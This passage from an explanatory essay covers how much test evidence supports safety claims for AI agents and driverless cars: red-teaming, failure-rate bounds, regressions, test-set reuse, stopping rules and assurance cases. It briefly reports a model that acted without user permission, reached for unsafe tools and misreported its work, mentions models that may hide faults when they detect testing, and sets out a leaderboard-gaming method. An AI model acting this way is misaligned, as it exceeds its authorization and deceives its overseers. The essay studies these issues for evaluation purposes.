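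The researchers never forecast more than three orders of magnitude ahead, and they drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source. A shop's later requests will differ from its test requests if its customers change or learn a trick from one another. The forecast also depends on risk rising gradually from the typical request to the worst. If the agent always fails on requests in Welsh and almost never on others, the ten highest scores in a test without Welsh won't reveal the problem. Measuring a 1 in 10,000 chance by repetition also takes tens of thousands of runs per request, although a tester can stop early on requests that are clearly not among the worst.

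### What red-teaming proves

In red-teaming, people or programs look for inputs that cause failure. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), the American military used the term by the 1960s for teams that played the Soviet Union. The shop might pay two people to spend a week trying to make the agent refund a stranger.

If testers can repeatedly make the agent pay the wrong person, the vendor has something specific to fix. The owner's claim that this happens on at most 1 in 10,000 requests could still be true, because customers may almost never send the kind of message the testers used. If 30 of the testers' 200 attempts worked, that 15 per cent success rate depends on their skill, their patience and when they decided to stop. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (*Comparison requires valid measurement*, 2026) examined when such rates count as measurements of safety and concluded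 that the conditions for comparing them between systems are rarely met. The failure rate in use can also change after the test. If someone publishes the trick and 1 per cent of requests use it, with the same 15 per cent success rate, the agent will pay the wrong person on 15 requests in 10,000.

A search that finds no failures proves little, because a different team might have found some. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) noted that red-teaming had missed various faults in general-purpose models. Critics have asked whether the practice is "security theater", and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that researchers have no agreed scope or criteria for it. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends it as a complement to fixed benchmarks, because people who adapt as they go can find failures that appear only after several exchanges. Red-teaming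 can usefully show that a failure exists, but it doesn't establish how much an unsuccessful search should reassure anyone.

### How much a clean result is worth

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, replies to the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless by calculating what a clean result is worth. The method compares two hypotheses: the system fails at an unacceptable rate p, or at an acceptable rate r × p, with r below 1. After n independent tests without a failure, the odds that the system is unacceptable change by the factor:

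Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − r × p)]<sup>n</sup>

Suppose the owner thinks the agent is equally likely to fail on 1 request in 10,000 or on half as many. After 30,000 clean tests, Λ is about 0.22, so the probability that the agent has the higher rate falls from 50 to 18 per cent. The same run supports the limit at 95 per cent confidence, but it is weaker evidence for choosing between two rates this close. Cutting the odds tenfold takes about 46,000 tests, and a hundredfold about 92,000. Turning the formula round gives the approximate number needed to reduce the odds to a chosen fraction τ:

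n ≈ −ln τ / [p × (1 − r)]

Kaur derives two theorems from this. If a tester can run at most N tests, a clean run can meet the chosen standard for any failure rate above −ln τ / [N × (1 − r)], but not for any rate below that. With 100,000 tests, r at one half and the lenient standard of halving the odds, the boundary is about 1 in 72,000. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that a result can change the odds. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary, but it lets a laboratory calculate before testing what a clean result would entitle it to claim.

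Eight published test suites contain 250 to 2,100 prompts each. If a system passes every prompt, seven of the suites are long enough to show at 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than 1 time in 100, but none is long enough to show that it fails less than 1 time in 1,000. Kaur also found that the prompts in two of the suites resemble one another about three times as closely as they resemble real user messages, so a system that passes them all may not do as well in ordinary use.

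Kaur claims that a clean run can be stronger evidence than a single failure. This is true when testers use 520 prompts to distinguish a failure rate of 1 per cent from one of 0.5 per cent. But a model with the higher rate should fail about five times in that many prompts, so a single failure also favours the lower rate. Both results are reassuring, so the comparison doesn't show that a clean run outweighs a discovered failure. For rare harms, a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean run. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, it carries about 266 times as much information.

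The same formula applies to skilled searches if the unit is a whole campaign instead of a prompt. An expert who tries 100 messages, choosing each one based on the last answer, has run one trial, because the attempts depend on one another. Let q<sub>1</sub> be the chance that such a campaign finds the failure in an unacceptable system and q<sub>0</sub> the chance that it finds the failure in an acceptable one. A campaign that finds nothing multiplies the odds that the system is unacceptable by (1 − q<sub>1</sub>) / (1 − q<sub>0</sub>). If q<sub>1</sub> is 0.9 and q<sub>0</sub> is 0.1, that factor is one ninth, which is about as much evidence as 4,400 fixed prompts provide when the unacceptable rate is 1 in 1,000. If q<sub>0</sub> is 0.85 instead, five campaigns that find nothing provide less evidence than that single one, because the method finds the failure almost as often in acceptable systems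 as in unacceptable ones. These rates are Kaur's illustrations, and nobody has measured them for a published method.

To measure q<sub>1</sub>, testers need a positive control, a system known to have the fault. The owner could disable the check on order numbers in a copy of the agent, give the copy to ten separate testers and count how many make it pay a stranger. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never publish how often their testers find the fault. The measurement is only useful to the extent that the planted fault resembles the real one. Ten testers who all find a missing check may still miss the agent confusing two people with the same name, and a model that can detect testing may not show a fault that the control does.

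Kaur writes that one result would move the limit, a proof or experiment showing that adaptive searching needs far fewer trials as failures become rarer. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues already avoid part of the limit in another way. Kaur's theorems assume that each test yields only a pass or a failure, but the forecasts use elicitation probabilities, which distinguish a request that nearly caused a failure from one that never came close. The forecasts assume that the worst scores keep rising along the same line, which a tester can check only within the range tested.

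## Fixing faults and testing again

Suppose the owner's tests turn up several kinds of wrong payment, and the vendor sends back a repaired agent a week later. The new agent probably fails less often, and the owner wants to know how much less often without running another 30,000 requests.

### Reliability growth

Reliability growth is the fall in a system's failure rate as people find and fix its faults. Engineers have built statistical models of it since the early 1970s. A tester runs a program on realistic inputs until it fails, a programmer repairs the fault, and the tester starts the program again. The runs should get longer as fewer faults remain. A model uses the lengths of the runs to estimate the program's current mean time to failure, the average time it will run before it next fails.

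Littlewood and Strigini give the results of one such model for a command and control system. The table shows some of them in units of running time.

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

From the first row to the last, test time grew almost twelvefold, but mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Littlewood and Strigini call this a law of diminishing returns and report seeing it consistently in their own work. In this table, mean time to failure grew roughly with the square root of test time. If that continued, reaching a mean time to failure of 10,000 units would take about 6.7 million units of testing.

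The returns diminish because some faults cause failures far more often than others, and testing finds those first. Suppose an ordinary refund program has three faults, which cause failures on 1 request in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. Random testing finds the most frequent one after about 100 requests on average, and removing it cuts the failure rate by 99 per cent. The next takes about 10,000 requests to find and the rarest about a million. Each repair therefore needs 100 times as much testing as the one before and prevents a hundredth as many failures.

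Real programs can have many rare faults. In Adams's 1984 IBM study, a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years. If a program contains 5,000 such faults, every copy fails about once a year because of them, but a tester who runs one copy for a year has only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of seeing any particular one. The maker of a product with 1,000 copies in use will hear about each fault roughly every five years.

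Growth models work well for modest targets, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that no single model is accurate for every program. A tester can run several on the same data and use the ones whose earlier predictions proved accurate. The tests must also resemble real use, because nobody knows how to convert a result from one setting to another. Zhao and colleagues fitted growth models to disengagements, the occasions on which a human driver takes over from a driverless car. They consider the forecasts useful for planning, but argue against basing safety decisions on them. Even if disengagements have fallen so far, the next software update can end the trend.

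### Extending the line

Butler and Finelli examined whether a growth model could shorten the million years of testing they had calculated for a flight computer. They used data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, A1, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. The figures lay fairly close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with each repair cutting the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value.

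At ten inputs a second, the flight computer's limit allows about 3 failures in 10<sup>15</sup> inputs. Butler and Finelli extended A1's line until it fell below this rate, which took 23 repairs. The last of the 23 faults would cause a failure about once in 10<sup>14</sup> inputs. At a tenth of a second per input, testers would need 340,000 years on average to see that failure once. The last fault in each of the other five programs would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

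This calculation favours the growth model because it assumes that a line fitted to six points holds for another 17 repairs and that every repair works. Even so, finding A1's last fault alone takes about a third as long as testing the finished computer directly. Butler and Finelli also considered an easier case, a system with one input a minute that testers can run 1,000 times faster than real time. The last fault would then take between 19 and 66 years to appear, depending on the program.

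The shop's limit of 1 failure in 10,000 is far easier to reach. On A1's line, the forecast failure rate at the next step after the sixth repair is about 6 in 100,000, which would already meet that limit. Nobody has tested the program at that step yet.

### Why a repair weakens earlier evidence

Suppose the agent handles 30,000 test requests without making a wrong payment. Staff then notice that it sometimes opens order 1034 when the customer wrote 1043, so the vendor adds an instruction to copy the order number from the message. Some customers also include their telephone number, and the new version mistakes part of it for an order number. The 30,000 results came from the earlier version, which the shop no longer uses.

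Most growth models assume that every repair succeeds, or average out the occasional setback. Littlewood and Strigini explain that a modeller can easily allow for repairs that do nothing by adding a probability that the failure rate stays the same. Repairs that create new faults are much harder to model, and in 1993 few researchers had tried. For a safety-critical system, a bad repair can raise the failure rate by any amount. Littlewood and Strigini say that engineers can regain the confidence they had before the last failure only by running the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair.

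Starting again from nothing seems wasteful when most of the system is the same as before. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the old record an engineer can keep, using the conservative Bayesian inference that let a fleet reach 95 per cent confidence with 69 million miles without a death. They added one more belief, the engineer's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. As before, the method uses the least favourable prior that fits the engineer's beliefs. With two versions, that prior divides its weight among three possibilities:

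| Possibility | Weight if 99% sure the new version is no worse | Weight if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions meet the strict goal | 89% | 70% |
| Both versions fail just above the limit | 10% | 10% |
| The old version is almost perfect and the new one fails just above the limit | 1% | 20% |

The 69 million miles without a death are evidence against both versions being bad, because a bad old version would have killed someone by then about half the time. They are not evidence against only the new version being bad, since an almost perfect old version would produce the same record. On the day of the update, confidence that the new car meets the limit therefore drops from 95 per cent to about 94 per cent if the engineer is 99 per cent sure, and to about 74 per cent if the engineer is 80 per cent sure. Only miles driven by the new version can restore the lost confidence.

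The table shows how far the new version must drive without a death to restore 95 per cent confidence. The last column applies the same formula to the shop, where the old agent passed 7,500 tests without a failure.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death | Further refund tests without a wrong payment |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | none |
| 99% | 19 million | about 2,100 |
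| 80% | 170 million | about 19,000 |

An engineer who ignored the old version and started afresh would need only 69 million miles instead of 170 million. Zhao and colleagues explain that this engineer must be 90 per cent confident that the new version meets the strict goal, whereas the engineer who needs 170 million miles claims only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one. If the engineering argument for the old version also holds for the new one, the second engineer should make it again.

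A longer record for the old version reduces the new miles required, up to a point. By the same formula, an engineer who is 99 per cent sure would need no new miles if the old version had driven about 93 million. Beyond a certain distance, the required miles rise again, because a longer record makes it more likely that the old version was exceptionally good, and so more likely that the new one is worse.

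### When the repair is retraining

Zhao and colleagues count a thoroughly retrained learned component as a new version. An engineer who has changed one line of readable code might reasonably be 99 per cent sure that the program is no worse. Retraining changes the numbers a model uses for every input, so the engineer needs evidence from tests to be similarly confident.

Suppose the owner runs the old and the retrained refund agents on the same 10,000 requests. The old one wrongly refuses 100 of them, and the new one wrongly refuses 80. The totals suggest a modest improvement, but a comparison request by request gives a different picture:

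| | New agent right | New agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent right | 9,860 | 40 |
| Old agent wrong | 60 | 40 |

Retraining fixed 60 requests but caused 40 regressions, which are requests that used to work and now fail. Regressions make up half of the new agent's 80 errors, so a customer who got refunds without trouble last month may now have to argue for one. An owner who retested only the 100 requests that had failed would see 40 failures and conclude that errors had fallen by 60 per cent, when they had fallen by only 20 per cent.

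The evidence that the new agent is better at all is also weaker than it looks. Only the 100 requests whose result changed, 60 fixes and 40 regressions, help show which agent is better. If the agents were equally good, each change would be as likely to be a fix as a regression, and 60 or more fixes would happen by chance about 3 per cent of the time. Some changes also come from randomness in the agent's answers. If the old agent fails 30 requests on a second run that it got right on the first, retraining probably caused only about 10 of the 40 regressions.

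Regressions can also stop reliability growth. Suppose a system starts with 100 errors, and each round of retraining fixes 60 per cent of the remaining errors and introduces 40 new ones. The number of errors falls to 80, 72 and 69, and settles at about 67. In the growth models, each repair removes a fault and leaves the rest of the program unchanged, so the failure rate keeps falling, if slowly. With retraining, the rate can settle at a level that depends on how much each round breaks.

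The total also counts every error equally. If the 60 fixes corrected refusals that staff could have reversed within a day, but one of the 40 regressions makes the agent send money to a stranger, the owner may prefer the old agent.

### Measuring and reducing regressions

In the 2021 paper *Positive-Congruent Training*, Sijie Yan and colleagues at Amazon studied regressions in image classifiers, which they call negative flips. The same year, Yuqing Xie and colleagues found negative flips across the tasks of GLUE, a standard collection of language tests, when one model replaced another. A better average score therefore did not guarantee that an answer a user relied on would stay correct.

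Regressions can do more harm than you would expect from their number. In a 2019 paper on teams of people and AI systems, Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed that an update can raise a system's accuracy and still make the team perform worse. People learn when to trust a system and when to check it. If shop staff know that the old agent is reliable on damaged goods and unreliable on gifts, they check the gift cases. An agent that is better on gifts but slightly worse on damaged goods would make its new mistakes in cases the staff don't check.

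One way to reduce regressions is to train the new model partly to imitate the old one. Yan and colleagues gave more weight in training to examples the old model had classified correctly, so that the new model would copy its successes more than its mistakes. Too much imitation can limit the improvement the update was meant to bring. Another way is to train several models from different random starting points and average their answers, so that their individual errors tend to cancel out. Yan and colleagues found that using such a group as the old model reduced regressions further without lowering the new model's accuracy. Running a group in daily use takes much more computing, though, because every model has to process every input.

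These experiments mostly concerned classifiers, for which each input has one right label and anyone with the test set can count the flips. Chatbots are harder to compare. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number is prime had dropped from 84 per cent in March to 51 per cent in June. The first version of their test contained only prime numbers, and critics pointed out that a model would score far lower on it just by switching from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "not prime". A later version included both kinds of number. An owner who builds a regression test only from requests that deserve a refund would make the same mistake, because an agent that approves everything would pass.

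The shop's owner cannot control how the vendor trains the model, but can ask for a fixed version that changes only on agreed dates. Before each switch, the owner can run the old and new versions on the same requests.

### How a test set wears out

If the vendor trains the new agent on the 100 requests that failed, they become leaked tests, and a perfect score on them is little evidence of how the agent will handle next month's requests. The owner can learn more by giving the vendor only 50 of them, picked at random. If the new agent handles all 50 of those but only 20 of the 50 that the vendor never saw, the repair works on roughly 40 per cent of such requests. With a sample of 50, the true share could be anywhere from about 28 to 54 per cent. The owner should also run the old agent on the unseen 50 again, because some of its failures may have been due to chance.

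A test set can become unreliable with reuse even if the vendor sees only the scores and never the questions. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt demonstrated this in 2015 with an attack on the public leaderboards that rank competing models. Suppose a competitor must label 1,000 photographs as damaged or undamaged, and half are damaged. Without looking at the photographs, the competitor submits 100 sets of random labels. Each scores about 50 per cent, give or take 1.6 points. The competitor then reverses every label in the sets that scored below half, which makes all 100 sets slightly better than chance on these photographs. A majority vote of the 100 sets scores about 60 per cent on the original photographs, but would score about 50 per cent on new ones.

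Blum and Hardt proposed a leaderboard that changes only when a new entry beats the best earlier score by a clear margin, which leaks much less information. The same year, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed another defence, which compares a model's score on the private test set with its score on the training data and gives the developer new information only if the two differ noticeably. It also adds a little random noise.

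Reuse has done less damage in practice than this attack suggests. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet's test set, the ranking of classifiers stayed mostly the same, although researchers had been choosing models by their scores on the original for years. In 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues examined more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle and found little evidence of substantial harm from reuse. But the people in those studies mostly used the scores to choose between models, whereas a vendor who trains on the failing requests can spoil a test set in a single round.

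Using new tests for every version does not completely remove the problem. Suppose the vendor keeps sending agents that fail on 1 request in 10,000, and the owner tests each one on 30,000 new requests. Each agent has a 5 per cent chance of passing, so after 14 versions it is more likely than not that one has passed, even though none was better than the first. An owner who expects up to ten versions could limit each one's chance of passing by luck to 0.5 per cent, which takes about 53,000 tests without a failure per version.

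The owner therefore needs two collections of requests. The first holds every request from earlier rounds, and the owner runs it after each change to find regressions, which are requests that used to work and now fail. Reusing the same requests is fine for this purpose. The second is a fresh random sample from the log, which the owner uses once to check the failure rate and then adds to the first collection.

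### Waymo's cars in closed lanes

Waymo's robotaxis provide a public example of failures that returned after a repair. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, contains Waymo's account of the first episode. On 11 April 2026, and five more times on 19 April, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on freeways in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve the cars' response to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

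Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. According to the filing, the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. The remedy was new software that recognized construction zones better, gave them more priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and all the driverless vehicles had the new software by 29 June.

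*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the cars drove into closed lanes again in eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo introduced new limits to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars entered freeway lanes marked as closed by cones.

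California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the latest incidents had come after corrective measures, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the two incidents it cited to 5 and 6 November, so they do not include the three cars of 9 November. Waymo then stopped freeway service in its other cities too. On 19 November it filed a second closed-lane recall, covering 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November it was still working on a permanent remedy and keeping its cars off freeways. None of the eleven autumn incidents led to a collision or an injury.

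These events prove that neither the June software nor the November limits stopped the cars from entering closed lanes. A single incident after each would have been enough. They do not show whether the June software made such failures rarer. The recall filings and reports list 13 incidents in April and May and 11 in the autumn, but comparing the rates requires knowing how many closed lanes the cars encountered, which depends on how many cars were on freeways and how much roadwork there was. The November recall also covers a newer generation of Waymo's system that the June recall did not.

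The counts are also less informative than they look because the incidents came in clusters. If the seven cars of 18 May met the same closure, they provide little more evidence than one car would, since copies of the same software tend to fail together. The kind of fault behind the later incidents is also unclear from the record. The June software may have covered only closures like those in Phoenix and the Bay Area, a later update may have brought the problem back, or the autumn closures may have exposed a different fault.

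After the June recall, Philip Koopman wrote in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that Waymo had already made quick fixes for cars that entered flooded roads and cars that passed stopped school buses, and that both problems had continued. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that regulators opened an inquiry into the school bus violations in November 2026 because most of those recorded had happened after Waymo said its software remedy was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

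Koopman's criticism of Waymo's checks on its quick fixes is persuasive, since the same kind of failure came back three times. It doesn't show how often Waymo's repairs fail in general, because successful repairs produced no recall or news and nobody outside the company can count them. Koopman also raises the plausible question of whether switching to end-to-end machine learning, where one learned system handles everything from the sensors to the steering, makes the problems harder to fix. But the recall filing doesn't say whether Waymo retrained a learned component or changed ordinary code. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found a falling crash rate in federal data, but that doesn't answer the question either, because the closed-lane incidents caused no crashes.

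A short period without incidents after the November limits would have proved little. There were eight incidents in the 37 days to 6 November, or about one every four and a half days. If the incidents were independent, there would have been about an even chance of going three days without one even if the limits had done nothing. By the rule of three, Waymo would have needed about two weeks without an incident, at the same amount of freeway driving, to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate had fallen at all. Showing a tenfold fall would have taken about 20 weeks without an incident, and longer if the incidents come in clusters.

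California will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. The conditions CBS News reports don't specify a failure rate or a number of miles. Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, who can take over before a car enters a closed lane. It will have to decide how to count those takeovers, because the car might have avoided the lane without help.

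## Deciding when to stop testing

The refund agent's owner could keep testing it on fresh requests after every repair and never switch it on. Testers mostly use four rules to decide when to stop. The table applies each rule to the claim that the agent pays the wrong person on at most 1 request in 10,000.

| Rule | The owner stops when | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical bound | 30,000 random requests have produced no wrong payment | The tests are independent and match real use, the oracle catches failures, and the agent stays the same |
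| No new failures | 5,000 requests in a row have shown no new kind of failure | The tests still reach new situations, and 5,000 is enough for the failure rate that matters |
| Cost limit | The next test costs more than it is likely to gain | The owner can put a price on a failure |
| Fixed budget | The money or the time runs out | The budget is large enough for the claim |

Only the statistical bound depends directly on the claim. If 5,000 requests produce no new kind of failure, the rule of three shows only that new kinds occur on fewer than about 6 requests in 10,000, which is six times the owner's limit. The WM-Cov rule for simulated driving therefore also requires a narrow uncertainty interval, and the Good-Turing estimate quantifies the kinds of failure still unseen.

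A fixed budget has the advantage that the results cannot influence the number of tests. If staff have time to judge 3,000 random requests and find no wrong payment, the owner can claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. These tests would not support the original claim if it was for a lower rate.

### When the next test costs more than it gains

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AdaStop*, worked out a cost rule for image classifiers. A person labels test photographs one at a time to see whether the classifier got them right. Each label costs c, and each error found is worth v. If the next photograph has a probability p of revealing an error, labelling it gains v × p on average and costs c, so the tester should stop when:

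p ≤ c / v

If a label costs $1 and finding an error is worth $20, the tester stops when p, the chance that the next label reveals an error, falls below 1 in 20. This rule works only if p falls as testing goes on, so AdaStop starts with the photographs the classifier is least confident about, where errors are most common. It estimates p from the last 20 labels.

In the main experiment, a classifier was wrong on 1,196 of 10,000 small photographs. Shen and colleagues compared several stopping rules by net value, which is $20 for each error found minus $1 for each label.

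| Stopping rule | Share of photographs labelled | Share of errors found | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaStop's default | 23.5% | 79.0% | $16,552 |
| 50 labels in a row without an error | 32.9% | 90.1% | $18,272 |
| 100 labels in a row without an error | 56.1% | 98.8% | $18,015 |
| Upper confidence bound on p falls below 5% | 60.3% | 99.0% | $17,647 |
| Label everything | 100% | 100% | $13,920 |

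Every rule that stopped early was worth more than labelling everything, which supports the basic idea. But the default stopped too soon by its own standard, because the next 940 or so photographs contained about 133 errors, a rate of 14 per cent, and the break-even rate was 5 per cent. It stopped too soon because it used a window of only 20 labels. Twenty labels can only give error rates in steps of 5 percentage points, so a rate "below 5 per cent" means no errors at all. When the true error rate is 14 per cent, a set of 20 labels has about a 5 per cent chance of containing no errors, and AdaStop checks a new set after every label, so it has many chances to stop by luck.

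AdaStop suits a tester who wants to find faults to repair, but it cannot support a claim about safety. The default left 251 errors among the 7,652 unlabelled photographs and found errors in 40 per cent of the labelled ones. The tester could not use either figure to estimate the classifier's error rate, having looked only at the hardest photographs. Putting the photographs in random order would allow such an estimate, but when Shen and colleagues did this, AdaStop stopped after about 1 per cent of them, because the early photographs happened to contain few errors and the error rate appeared to be falling. The hardest-first ordering also puts the classifier's confident errors, such as those caused by the grey-table shortcut, near the end of the queue.

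The cost rule also saves nothing when failures are rare and expensive. If the shop's owner thinks finding a wrong payment is worth 10,000 times the cost of a test, the break-even failure rate is 1 in 10,000. The owner then needs about 30,000 random tests without a failure to be confident that the rate is that low.

### Stopping when the result looks good

Optional stopping means checking after every test and stopping as soon as the results look good. It inflates confidence in any kind of test. Suppose the owner plans 30,000 tests with no failures allowed. One wrong payment appears, so the owner extends the test to 47,400, which allows one failure, and extends it again if a second appears. Each of these tests is valid at 95 per cent confidence if the owner chooses it in advance and runs only that one. The last column shows what happens if the owner tries them in turn on an agent that fails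 on exactly 1 request in 10,000.

| Tests so far | Failures allowed | Chance that the agent has passed by now |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 47,400 | 1 | 7.6% |
| 63,000 | 2 | 9.4% |
| 77,500 | 3 | 10.8% |

The second row is the sum of two chances of passing. The agent gets through the first 30,000 tests without a failure 5.0 per cent of the time. It fails exactly once in them 14.9 per cent of the time, and then gets through the next 17,400 without a failure 17.6 per cent of the time, which adds 2.6 per cent. After four attempts, the chance of accepting this agent is more than twice what the owner would report. If the owner kept testing indefinitely, they would be certain to accept it, because random variation would eventually produce a total that looked good enough.

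The simplest correction is to divide the 5 per cent among the planned checks. If the owner wants two checks, each can have 2.5 per cent. The agent then passes with no failures in 36,900 tests or with at most one failure in 55,700 tests.

Sequential tests let the owner decide after every result whether to stop. Abraham Wald developed the best-known one during the Second World War. The owner chooses a good failure rate, say 1 in 100,000, and a bad one, say 1 in 10,000, and keeps a score that starts at 1. After each request, the owner multiplies the score by the probability of the result at the good rate, divided by its probability at the bad rate. A request without a wrong payment multiplies the score by 0.99999 / 0.9999, or about 1.00009. A wrong payment multiplies it by 0.00001 / 0.0001, or one tenth. The owner accepts the agent if the score reaches 20.

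A bad agent's score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and plays only fair games. The gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever holding £20, so the agent has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching a score of 20, however often the owner checks. Wu and Kawai (2025), in *Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods*, trace stopping rules of this kind back to a 17th-century problem about gamblers going broke.

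This freedom requires some extra tests. An agent without failures reaches a score of 20 after about 33,300 tests instead of 30,000, and an agent with one failure after about 58,900 instead of 47,400. The owner can also stop early with a bad agent, for example by rejecting it when the score falls below one twentieth, which would happen after two wrong payments in the first 10,000 tests. The choice of the good rate matters, though. An agent that fails on 1 request in 20,000 meets the owner's limit, but this test would probably reject it because its failures lower the score faster than its successes raise it.

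Some statisticians hold that the same data should count as the same evidence no matter what rule ended the test. Conservative Bayesian inference works this way because its formula uses only the numbers of tests and failures. An owner who uses it doesn't have to correct for checking early, but does have to defend the prior.

### How developers of driving systems decide

For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who test driving systems about how they decide when to stop testing. Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewees came from nine companies in Sweden, China, Germany, Britain, Japan and Belgium, and seven of the companies had more than 1,000 employees. They included testers, engineers and managers with two to twelve years of experience in automated driving.

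None of the four stopping rules was dominant. One manager judged results against requirements the team had set before testing. Two interviewees used measures of performance and coverage to decide whether to continue, and two relied partly on engineering experience when the stopping point was unclear. Two said that time and resources affected how much they tested, and Song and colleagues report that such limits can force teams to accept known weaknesses.

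Two interviewees described a version of the no-new-failures rule, in which a team moves on once it has collected enough driving data and the car still behaves as expected. One of them worked with mileage targets for successive stages of release, and the other stressed how hard it is to say how many miles are enough. Meeting a mileage target is evidence of safety only if someone has derived the target from a failure rate, as Kalra and Paddock did for deaths.

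Another interviewee considered certification a minimum standard because its scenarios are known in advance. They saw comparison with human drivers as a higher standard. Developers rarely publish comparable results, so companies cannot easily use one another as a benchmark. The interviewees suggested practical ways to collect more scenarios and make simulators more realistic, but they reported no generally effective way to decide what "safe enough" means or to argue that a learned driving system has reached it.

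Interviews with nine people, seven of them existing contacts of the researchers, cannot show how common any of these practices is. Song and colleagues also relied on the interviewees' accounts and did not inspect any test records. But the interviewees are unlikely to have understated how systematic their own companies are, so the finding that judgement fills the gaps is probably right.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

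Test results can also lead a developer not to release a model. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI had confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe, and was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done.

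Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "model laziness" but had fallen short on staying within its authorization and telling users what work it had done, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. These results may be connected, since an agent that pushes through obstacles is also more likely to exceed its authorization. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that Jain called the right balance difficult to find and that OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the decline.

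Rejecting a system usually takes far less evidence than accepting one. If a developer allows 1 failure in 1,000 tasks, supporting that limit takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. But if the system fails 10 times in the first 1,000 tests, the developer can stop there, because a system at the limit would fail that often only about one time in nine million. Press reports on GPT-6.1 Astra include neither its failure rates nor OpenAI's thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell how far short it fell.

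OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety report on a successor to GPT-6.1, on 17 November, seven weeks later. Tests become less reliable with reuse, so a buyer should ask whether OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 on tasks it had not used for GPT-6.1.

### The assurance case

Engineers in critical industries do not rely on test results alone. They combine the results with other evidence in an assurance case. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, written for the American Defense Department, define it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim about a system is true. The argument starts from one main claim and divides it into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. For the shop's claim about wrong payments, it might look like this:

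| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The tests match real requests | Random sample from a year's log | Customers write differently to an agent than to staff |
| The oracle catches wrong payments | It flagged the wrong payments that staff planted | Mistakes of a kind that nobody planted |
| The agent fails on at most 1 test request in 10,000 | 30,000 tests without a failure | Someone chose when to stop after seeing the results |
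| The agent in use is the one the owner tested | Fixed version from the vendor | An update without notice |

The main claim holds only if all four supporting claims do. If the owner is 95 per cent sure of each, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 20 per cent. Another 30,000 tests would strengthen only the claim in the third row. An owner who is unsure whether the tests match real requests would do better to spend the money on checking that.

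Writing the case down also brings together people who would otherwise work separately. Kapusta and colleagues give the example of a robot whose security testers look only for ordinary software weaknesses, while a safety board checks only its mechanical parts. Both could approve the robot without noticing that someone could make it move dangerously by feeding its sensors misleading data. They add that the case must include a plan for retesting, because the system and its surroundings will change.

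Bloomfield and Rushby want critics to examine the case and try to defeat it. They say that before testing critical software, engineers have to list the hazards, write requirements that remove or reduce them, and show that the design meets the requirements and the program meets the design. The engineers also have to show that anything else in the program, such as unused parts of a software library, does no harm. They then only need tests to look for mistakes in that reasoning, and the stronger prior reduces the number of tests needed. For a large neural network, the argument stops at the design, because nobody can trace how the network's numbers produce the behaviour the requirements describe.

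### Guarding the learned part or assuring it

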